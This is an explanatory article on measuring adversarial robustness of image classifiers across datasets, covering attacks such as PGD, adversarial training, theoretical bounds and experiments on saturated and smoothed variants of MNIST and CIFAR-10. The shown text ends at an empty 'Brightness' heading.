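# Evaluating adversarial robustness across datasets and under semantics-preserving input changes

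## What robust accuracy measures and what a comparison between datasets assumes

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. For image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, researchers usually report it as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every alteration the attacker is allowed to make, typically a small change to each pixel. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy depends on how the images are presented as well as on the classifier. It can change by tens of percentage points after a semantics-preserving transformation, such as stronger contrast or softer edges, that leaves the correct label the same for a human viewer.

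### The attacker

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker builds to make a model err. In a picture, the change can be too small for a person to see. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004, and credits two groups, one led by Szegedy and the other by Biggio, with independently finding an effective way to construct them for neural networks in 2013.

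Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one a claim is often impossible to refute or trivially false. Most work on image classifiers lets the attacker edit pixel values directly and counts any wrong label as a success. It also assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST explains that the assumption is meant to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues also cite the old rule from cryptography that a defence should not rely on keeping its workings secret.

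The perturbation size ε is the largest change the threat model allows. It can be interpreted only with a norm (a way of measuring the change) and a pixel scale. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Suppose ε is 8/255 (about 0.031) in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which are usually divided by 255 before they reach the classifier, so this ε allows a change of up to eight brightness steps. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because pixel values can't be negative. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Shifting all of them by eight steps makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual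 ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for images of this size. However, that ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by half the full range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. Each limit therefore permits changes that the other rules out, so robust accuracy in one norm cannot be substituted for robust accuracy in the other.

Within the limit, the attacker looks for the change that hurts the model most. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method. It computes how the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value, and moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD returns to the nearest allowed point before going on:

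$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back onto the allowed region. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a pixel that starts at 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if its gradient stays positive, and then remains at 128. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

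Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small after the attacker has done its worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

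Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the model on the perturbed versions with their correct labels. This makes the model more resistant to attack but lowers its accuracy on clean, unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

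### Why an attack gives too high a figure

For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and δ ranges over the changes that leave a valid image. The minimum makes the measure strict: one successful perturbation is enough to lose the image. Since "no change at all" is among the allowed perturbations, an image that the model already gets wrong counts as lost too, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. That ceiling matters as soon as datasets differ in difficulty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a model for ImageNet, a collection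 of photographs in 1,000 classes, that had a robust accuracy of 27.6%. Its clean accuracy was only 63.4%, so more than a third of the images were lost before any attack began.

Accuracy under ordinary noise can be estimated by averaging over a few hundred random samples, but those samples can miss the worst case. Computing the minimum exactly under ℓp limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Testers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This count includes all the truly robust images, plus any others for which the attack failed to find a change that causes an error. It can be too high but never too low, and a stronger attack brings it closer to the true value, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient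 Descent* (2025) also explains.

A stronger attack can substantially lower the robust accuracy measured for the same model. Mądry and colleagues attacked their own model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with increasing effort. It correctly classified 95.6% of the test images under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Croce and Hein later tested models from the same work with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST and from the reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10.

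A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof, for a particular image, that no allowed perturbation changes the correct prediction. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified robust accuracy, and it can only be too low, because a robust image may lack a proof. So

$$\text{certified robust accuracy} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks are sometimes close. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST model with a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between two values 0.64 points apart. Such a small gap is unusual. Certified accuracy is often far below true robust accuracy, especially when the model was not trained for certification, so Croce and colleagues rank models by attacks alone.

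Even an exact robust accuracy would describe the model at only one ε. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, distinguishes robust accuracy from measures of the smallest change needed to fool the model on each image. A robustness curve holds both kinds of information, because it plots the share of test images that an attacker can get misclassified at each ε. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues shows why the curve is useful. It was trained at ε = 0.3, does well up to that value, and loses accuracy sharply at slightly larger values.

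### The datasets and their customary limits

Seven datasets recur in the experiments. For three of them, Croce and colleagues' ranking uses fixed ℓ∞ limits, taken from earlier work and small enough that the correct label should not change. Croce and Hein use the same limits, as well as 0.3 for MNIST and an ℓ2 limit of 3 for ImageNet. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) carries its MNIST experiments over to Fashion-MNIST. For SVHN and GTSRB, readers have to look up the limit in each paper.

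| Dataset | What it holds | Customary ε (pixel values from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes | ℓ∞: 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing in the same format as MNIST, 10 classes | Varies by paper; sometimes the MNIST value |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | ℓ∞: 8/255; ℓ2: 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in the same format as CIFAR-10, 100 classes | ℓ∞: 8/255; ℓ2: 0.5 |
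| SVHN | Colour photographs of digits in house numbers, 10 classes | Varies by paper |
| GTSRB | Colour photographs of German traffic signs, 43 classes | Varies by paper |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs of objects and animals, 1,000 classes | ℓ∞: 4/255; ℓ2: 3 |

Values of ε can be compared directly only if they use the same pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues write ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. On a common scale, the MNIST attacker can change each pixel value by nearly ten times as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker, even though the ε written for MNIST is the smaller number.

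### The puzzle of 2019

That makes the results odd. Ding and colleagues started from the figures then current for adversarial training: 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The CIFAR-10 model did about half as well against a much more tightly limited attacker. The obvious explanation is that photographs are harder to classify than digits, but the best clean accuracies on the two datasets were within 3 points of each other. (That comparison concerns the best models with ordinary training. The two adversarially trained models had clean accuracies of 98.8% and 87.3%, so a part of the gap was there before any attack.)

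These are historical figures. By March 2021, a model in the ranking by Croce and colleagues had reached 66.56% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, with extra training data. The 2019 figures matter here because they raised the question of why one dataset is so much harder to defend than another when both are about equally easy to classify.

The two numbers alone are not enough to answer the question, because the data, the networks and the training attacks all differ. MNIST images have 784 pixel values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, while CIFAR-10 pixels spread over the whole range. The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers, and was trained against 40-step attacks. The CIFAR-10 network was a wide residual network trained against 7-step attacks. Xiong and colleagues list dimensionality, the distance between classes and the number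 of training samples among the properties of data that affect robustness, and note that most such properties are hard to change one at a time.

Using 89.3% and 45.8% to compare the datasets also assumes that both attacks came equally close to the true worst case, which is doubtful. In Croce and Hein's tests, the most effective single attack on MNIST models was usually one that uses no gradients, whereas on CIFAR-10 it was usually a variant of PGD. The same PGD run may therefore overstate robustness by different amounts on the two datasets. The comparison also assumes that perturbation limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are comparably demanding, but nothing in the definition of robust accuracy supports this.

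### Where the transformation comes in

One way to avoid this problem is to keep the dataset and change only how its images look. Each such experiment answers one of three questions, and readers often mistake the answer to one for the answer to another. The questions differ in which images the model trained on and whether the attacker acts before or after the transformation. Here the transformation $T$ is binarisation, which rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1.

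The simplest experiment tests a finished model $f$, trained on ordinary images, on transformed ones. The tester checks whether $f(T(x)) = y$, or, with an attacker added, whether $f(T(x)+\delta) = y$ for every allowed $\delta$. The result shows how well the model will perform if the camera or the lighting changes. It doesn't show whether transformed images are inherently harder to defend, since a model trained on them might do well. Croce and colleagues keep a separate ranking for common image corruptions, which uses this type of test without an attacker and averages accuracy over kinds and severities of corruption.

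When $T$ is instead a preprocessing step, it is part of the classifier. The attacker perturbs the original image, and $T$ rounds the result before passing it to a model $h$. The requirement is $h(T(x+\delta)) = y$, with ε measured on the original image. This is the right way to test whether preprocessing protects a real system against people who tamper with its inputs, but it cannot show that the task has become easier to learn robustly. The test is also easy to get wrong because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD finds no direction to move in and may overstate robustness. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with zero gradients from their ranking for this reason.

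Ding and colleagues asked the remaining question, which they distinguished from the other two. They made copies of a dataset, called dataset variants, by applying the same transformation to every training and test image, and then trained and attacked a new model on each copy. The requirement is $h(T(x)+\delta) = y$. The attacker perturbs the image after the transformation, and ε applies to the transformed image.

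The same trained model $h$ can have different robust accuracies in the last two tests, because the attacker can change its input by different amounts. If a pixel's original value is 0.49 and ε is 8/255, the attacker in the preprocessing test can raise it to 0.52. The rounding step turns that into 1, so the model receives white instead of black. On the binarised variant, the pixel is already 0 when the attack starts, and the attacker can raise it only to 0.031, a barely visible grey. For a pixel at 0.30, preprocessing removes any change the attacker can make, while on the variant the attacker can still raise the pixel to 0.031.

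Only the experiment on dataset variants bears directly on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 puzzle. It keeps the labels, the number of images, the network and ε fixed, and uses clean accuracy under ordinary training to check that the transformed images still contain the information needed to tell the classes apart. If robust accuracy still changes, as it did by tens of points on altered copies of CIFAR-10, the form of the images explains the change, at least under the training method used. How far that method falls short of the best possible robust classifier is unknown, so a better method might do well on a variant where this one scores low. High robust accuracy on a variant also does not make ordinary photographs safer from an attacker who alters them before the transformation is applied.

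## Why a change that keeps the meaning can change robust accuracy

An invertible transformation, one that a computer could undo exactly, cannot change the error of the best possible classifier, so clean accuracy can serve as a check on a dataset variant. This guarantee does not hold when an attacker can perturb the inputs.

### Clean error survives an invertible transformation

The Bayes classifier gives every image its most probable label, and no classifier makes fewer errors on average. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is above zero only if some images could belong to more than one class, such as a carelessly written 4 that could be a 9. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) treat the Bayes error as a natural measure of how hard a task is and prove that it stays the same under any invertible transformation.

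Ding and colleagues give a shorter argument. Let $T$ be the transformation and $h$ any classifier for the original images. On a transformed image $T(x)$, the classifier $h \circ T^{-1}$ first undoes $T$ and then applies $h$. It predicts $h(x)$, so it errs on exactly the same images as before. In the other direction, any classifier $g$ for the transformed images has a counterpart $g \circ T$ for the originals. The two tasks therefore offer the same set of error rates, and the lowest is the same too:

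$$\inf_{g}\Pr[g(T(x)) \neq y] \;=\; \inf_{h}\Pr[h(x) \neq y]$$

The argument covers all possible classifiers, including ones that no training method would find. A real network is trained on a limited number of images and may learn one version of them more easily than another. Theisen and colleagues distinguish difficulty due to the data distribution from difficulty due to having too few samples, and the invariance concerns only the first. The invariance also requires $T$ to be invertible. Binarisation isn't, since pixel values of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1. Merging images in this way can raise the Bayes error but never lower it.

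### Robust error depends on distances

Robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy. To repeat the proof for robust error, let the attacker move the transformed image to any valid image within ε of $T(x)$, a set written $B_\varepsilon(T(x))$. The classifier $h \circ T^{-1}$ still undoes $T$, but undoing $T$ carries the attacker's whole set back to

$$T^{-1}\big(B_\varepsilon(T(x))\big)$$

The proof would work if this set were the same as $B_\varepsilon(x)$, which it is when $T$ preserves all distances. Turning a photograph into its negative ($x \mapsto 1-x$) or its mirror image preserves all distances, so the lowest attainable robust error is the same on negatives as on the originals. Most transformations, however, stretch some differences between images and shrink others.

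Suppose each image is a single pixel, with value 0.45 in one class and 0.55 in the other, the classes are equally common, and ε is 0.1. The attacker can change either image to 0.5. Any classifier must give 0.5 a single label, so under attack it gets at least one class wrong, and its robust error is at least 50%. A steep contrast curve could map 0.45 to 0.1 and 0.55 to 0.9. With the same ε, the attacker can then raise the first value only to 0.2 and lower the second only to 0.8, so a threshold at 0.5 is always right. The Bayes error is zero both before and after the change, but the lowest attainable robust error falls from 50% to zero.

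### A boundary on one pixel and a boundary on the sum

With many pixels, an attacker can also add up tiny changes. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with images drawn uniformly from the cube $[0,1]^d$, which means that each of the $d$ pixel values is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The label is 1 if the first pixel value exceeds 1/2, and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the boundary as $x_1 = 0$, but its labels put it at $x_1 = 1/2$.)

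The attacker can change the prediction here only by changing the first pixel, and this works when that pixel lies within ε of 1/2. That interval has width 2ε, so the robust error of the Bayes classifier is 2ε, or about 6.3% at ε = 8/255, regardless of how many other pixels the image has.

Next, an invertible map $T$ sends the images labelled 1 to the half of the cube where the pixel values add up to more than $d/2$, and the images labelled 0 to the other half. The paper says only that such a map is easy to construct, leaving implicit that $T$ must also preserve the uniform distribution. Otherwise, $T$ could squeeze the two classes into opposite corners of the cube, where they would be easy to defend. A suitable map exists because the two classes and the two target halves all have the same volume, though it would scramble any real picture.

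The Bayes error is still zero. The attacker, however, can now shift every pixel by ε in the same direction and so move the sum $S$ by up to $d\varepsilon$. An image is safe only if $S$ is further than that from $d/2$. Ding and colleagues take 1/4 as the variance of a pixel value, which is the most that any quantity between 0 and 1 can have. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

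$$\Pr\big[\,|S - d/2| \ge d\varepsilon\,\big] \;\le\; \frac{d/4}{(d\varepsilon)^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

The robust error is therefore at least $1 - 1/(4d\varepsilon^2)$. For $d = 3072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $d\varepsilon^2$ is about 3.02 and the bound is about 0.92.

The bound is valid but loose. A uniform pixel value has variance 1/12, which raises it to 0.97, and the true figure is closer still to 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 16, while the attacker can move it by about 96. (Pixels near 0 or 1 can't move by the full ε, but this shortens the attacker's reach by less than 2%.)

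The Bayes classifier has a robust error of 0.92, but other classifiers can have a lower one. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers 1 has a robust error of 0.5, because the attacker cannot influence it. The two versions of the task show that a classifier with perfect clean accuracy can be nearly safe in one version and almost entirely vulnerable in another.

### How saturation changes the attacker's reach

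The scrambling map is a mathematical device. Ding and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 use a transformation that leaves pictures recognisable, called saturation, which acts on each pixel value separately:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At $p = 2$ nothing changes. Larger values of $p$ push pixels towards 0 or 1, and in the limit of infinite $p$ saturation becomes binarisation. For any finite $p$ the formula has an inverse, with the exponent turned over:

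$$x = \mathrm{sign}(2\hat{x}-1)\,\frac{|2\hat{x}-1|^{p/2}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The inverse converts an attack on the saturated image into a change to the original. For example, an attacker might add 8/255 to a pixel of an image saturated with $p = 4$, for which the inverse squares $|2\hat{x}-1|$.

Saturation leaves an exactly mid-grey pixel at 0.5. An attack that raises the saturated pixel by eight brightness steps, or 8/255, makes $2\hat{x}-1$ equal to 16/255, or about 0.063. Squaring this gives 0.0039, and half of that is 0.0020, so the attack corresponds to a change of only about half a brightness step in the original image.

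If the pixel is at 0.9, saturation moves it to about 0.947. A change of 8/255 from there, in either direction, corresponds to a change of about 14/255 in the original image. For small changes, saturation reduces how much the attacker can change the original pixel if its value is between 0.375 and 0.625, and increases it outside that range.

Saturation at a fixed ε therefore gives the attacker less room in the mid-greys and more in the bright and dark parts of a picture. Which effect matters more depends on which pixels distinguish the classes, so we can't predict from the calculation whether robustness will rise or fall. In experiments on CIFAR-10, it rose.

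At a finite $p$, the saturation formula has an inverse, so it loses no information by itself. The accuracy of ordinary training fell at the strongest saturation levels, and Ding and colleagues suggest that this happened because the images had lost information. The Bayes error can have risen only if numerical rounding merged different pixel values. Otherwise, the images were harder for the network to learn from.

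### Rounding removes the attack on binary images

At the far end of the saturation scale the situation becomes simple. Suppose every pixel value is 0 or 1 and ε is below 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker can raise a 0 to less than 0.5 or lower a 1 to more than 0.5, and rounding restores the original value in both cases. For every allowed δ,

$$\mathrm{round}(x + \delta) = x$$

On a binarised dataset, a rounding step placed in front of any classifier $h$ recovers the clean image from every attack with ε below 0.5. The combined classifier's robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy, and the lowest attainable robust error equals the Bayes error. This range of ε includes the usual ℓ∞ limits on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

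At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every binary image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, so it can be robust on at most one class. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The best possible robust accuracy on binary data therefore stays constant for ε below 0.5 and drops abruptly at 0.5.

A network benefits only if it learns something like the rounding step, which seems feasible on binarised MNIST. Ding and colleagues trained a network on that dataset whose certified robust accuracy was 97.00%, within one percentage point of its clean accuracy.

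### Evenly spread data are hard to defend

Data that fill the cube evenly behave in the opposite way, because of a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the volume lies close to any set that takes up a fair share of it. For a set $A$ in the cube, let $A_\varepsilon$ contain all points within Euclidean distance ε of $A$. Then

$$\mathrm{vol}(A_\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{vol}(A)) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi}\big)$$

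where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The inequality comes from the normal distribution, for which mathematicians know the exact answer: among all sets of a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest neighbourhood. Applying $\Phi$ to each coordinate turns normally distributed points into uniform ones and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$. This produces the factor in the formula.

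Ding and colleagues apply the bound to a classifier with perfect clean accuracy on ten equally common classes. Each class's region has volume 0.1, and the rest of the cube has volume 0.9. With ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the bound gives $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) + 0.5\sqrt{2\pi}) \approx \Phi(1.282 + 1.253) \approx 0.9944$. So at most 0.0056 of the cube lies more than 0.5 away from any point the classifier labels differently. That is 5.6% of the class, so at least 94% of the class is vulnerable.

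The dimension $d$ does not appear in this calculation, but it affects how small the attack is relative to the distance between points. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points in the cube are typically about 22.6 apart, so an attacker who can move a point by 0.5 can cover only about 2% of that distance.

Ding and colleagues repeat the calculation for points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, where ε = 0.09 is enough to make 97% of them vulnerable. They think this suggests that the cube is safer, and that CIFAR-10 may resemble the ball more than MNIST does. But the two values of ε aren't directly comparable. Random points in the ball are only about 1.4 apart, so 0.09 is over 6% of the typical distance, a larger share than ε was in the cube.

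In the ℓ∞ norm the guarantee for the cube is much weaker. Any change with an ℓ2 length below ε is also within an ℓ∞ limit of ε, so the same formula applies, but at ε = 8/255 it guarantees only that 13% of the points are vulnerable. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that a better proof could close little of this gap, since some sets nearly match the bound. The task with a boundary on one pixel illustrates this, because its robust error is 2ε in any number of dimensions.

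### Why the bound does not carry over to photographs

Real images don't fill the cube evenly. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and almost every random point in the cube looks like static. Shafahi and colleagues allow for this with a quantity $U_c$, the highest density that class $c$ reaches anywhere, on a scale where the uniform distribution has density 1. If the safe part of the cube has volume $V$, at most a share $U_c V$ of the class can lie in it. For a class whose region covers no more than half of the cube, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong or the attacker can flip in the ℓ2 norm is at least

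$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The printed theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent; Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct it to $\pi$.)

If $U_c$ is large, the expression becomes negative and guarantees nothing. For binary images, $U_c$ is infinite because they all lie on corners of the cube, which have no volume, so the rounding argument and the concentration bound can both be true.

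Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how small a volume each image class occupies. For each class, they drew the smallest box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. On photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80, which corresponds to a volume of about $e^{-2458}$. They estimated that the mean squared change per pixel value in a typical successful attack is between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. For a change of $10^{-4}$, the bound is roughly $-10^{1066}$.

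The estimate is rough. A box with nonzero volume needs more images than pixel values, and each seed class had only 300 images, so the researchers generated 100 altered copies of each by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering. They describe these copies as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. Still, $\lambda$ would have to fall below 0.001 before the bound excluded anything, and an error that large is very unlikely.

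A class that occupies a tiny volume isn't necessarily safe either, because another tightly packed class can lie right next to it, so the distance between classes also matters. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated, meaning that nearly all its images lie in a very small volume, but the converse is false. Xiong and colleagues use "concentrated" to mean concentration of measure, where a region grows quickly when expanded, and report that highly concentrated datasets in this sense are inevitably non-robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling tightly packed classes "localized".

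### Robustness can need more training images

Even if a robust classifier exists, a training method has to find it from a limited number of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares two artificial tasks that are equally easy without an attacker. In each task, an unknown vector $\theta$ describes a typical member of the class labelled $y = +1$, and $-\theta$ describes a typical member of the only other class, labelled $y = -1$.

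In the Gaussian task, an example $x$ with label $y$ is $y\theta$ plus normally distributed noise in each of the $d$ coordinates. The entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of about $d^{1/4}$, so each coordinate is mostly noise. One training example is still enough for a clean error of at most 1%. The classifier stores $w = yx$ from that example and labels a new one by the sign of its inner product with $w$. In this inner product, the signal adds up over all coordinates to about $d$, while the noise largely cancels.

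An attacker limited to ε per coordinate undoes this advantage by pushing each coordinate against the sign of $w$. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$, and in that sum the noise doesn't cancel. With one example the loss is roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma$, which exceeds the signal $d$ once ε is larger than about $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the classifier needs

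$$\frac{\varepsilon d \sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \lesssim d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that about this many examples suffice for ε up to 1/4, and that no learning method works with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. Below that number, the expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

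In the Bernoulli task, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with $y\theta$ slightly more often than not. Again, one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, but linear classifiers need many more to become robust. However, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 recovers the clean input for any ε below 1 (0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1), so one example is enough for robustness too.

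The researchers tested the idea on real images by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters. The network then needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where most pixels are not close to black or white. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% on test images, a pattern that a shortage of data would produce.

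Xiong and colleagues caution that uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli models rest on unrealistic assumptions about data, and the constants in these theorems are unknown, so nobody can use the theorems to calculate how many photographs a robust classifier would need. The theorems do provide a second possible explanation for low robust accuracy on a dataset variant, which is that a good robust classifier exists but there are too few training images to find it. The other possibility is that the transformation brought the classes too close together for the chosen ε, in which case no amount of data would help. Ding and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed in their main comparisons, so those results alone can't show which explanation is right.

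## Training and testing on altered copies of the same dataset

Ding and colleagues began with pixel values, the most visible difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. They gradually made MNIST less binary and CIFAR-10 more binary, and measured robust accuracy at each stage.

### The procedure

On MNIST they used smoothing, which averages each pixel with its neighbours in a small square and keeps the larger of the average and the original value. White strokes stay white, and their edges fade into grey. The smoothing level is the side length of the square in pixels. On CIFAR-10 they used saturation, the contrast curve from the previous section, which leaves the image unchanged at level 2 and binarises it at an infinite level.

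The same experiment works with any transformation that has an adjustable strength:

1. Apply the transformation at several strengths to every training and test image, and keep the labels. Each strength gives one dataset variant.
2. Train a network in the ordinary way on each variant and measure its clean accuracy. If this falls well below the figure for the original images, the classification task itself has become harder, and the variant no longer isolates robustness.
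3. Train a new network adversarially on each variant, with the same architecture, ε and training settings throughout.
4. Attack each of these networks on its own transformed test images. Use the same attack and the same ε, measured on the transformed pixels.
5. Record the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy and the share of predictions that the attack fails to change.

Ding and colleagues used these settings:

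| | MNIST variants | CIFAR-10 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet5: two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 channels, then a layer of 1,024 units | WideResNet-28-4: 28 layers, four times the basic width |
| Training | 100,000 steps of 50 images | 80,000 steps of 128 images |
| Test attack | PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, 40 steps of 0.01 | PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, 10 steps of 2/255 |

Most of the settings come from Mądry and colleagues. Ding and colleagues looked for better ones by hand in their first experiment, found none, and kept the same settings for nearly all their later experiments.

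The CIFAR-10 network also standardises each image by subtracting its mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. Because ε applies to the pixels before this step, the same attack produces a smaller change in the network's input when the image has more contrast. A change of 8/255 becomes 0.125 if the standard deviation is 0.25, but 0.063 if it is 0.5, as in an image that is half pure black and half pure white.

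### How far robust accuracy moved

All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the share of predictions, right or wrong, that the attack did not change.

| Variant | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
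| MNIST, smoothing 5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| MNIST, smoothing 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 64 | 89.6 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 99.1 |
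| CIFAR-10, binarised | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 99.2 |

On MNIST, robust accuracy is 15 points lower on the most heavily smoothed digits than on the binarised ones, although ordinary training reaches at least 98.5% clean accuracy on every variant. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rises by 46.4 points from level 1, where the pictures are greyer than the originals, to level 16, where they look garish but a person can still tell what they contain. Clean accuracy under ordinary training stays between 92.9% and 95.2% across these levels.

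(The running text of the paper puts robust accuracy at 79.7% by level 16. That is the figure for fully binarised images, and the paper's own table has 79.4% at level 16.)

### Lost accuracy and vulnerability

A robust accuracy of 79.4% could mean that an attacker can flip many correct predictions, or that the network makes many mistakes without any attack. To tell these apart, Ding and colleagues also measured robustness with respect to predictions, which is the share of images for which the attack fails to change the label the network gave the clean image, whether or not that label was correct. A wrong prediction that the attack fails to change counts as a success in this measure but a failure in robust accuracy.

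On the original CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network misclassified 14.6% of the test images before any attack, and the attack raised its error rate by 42.2 percentage points. At level 16, it misclassified 20.1% before the attack, which added only half a point. The attack left 98.4% of its predictions at that level unchanged, and nearly all of its errors were already present before the attack.

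On MNIST digits at smoothing level 8, the network misclassified 2.1% of clean images, and the attack lowered accuracy by a further 14.8 percentage points. The loss of robust accuracy on MNIST therefore came almost entirely from vulnerability to the attack. On CIFAR-10, saturation removed most of the vulnerability but also lowered clean accuracy somewhat, which robust accuracy alone would not show.

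### Brightness

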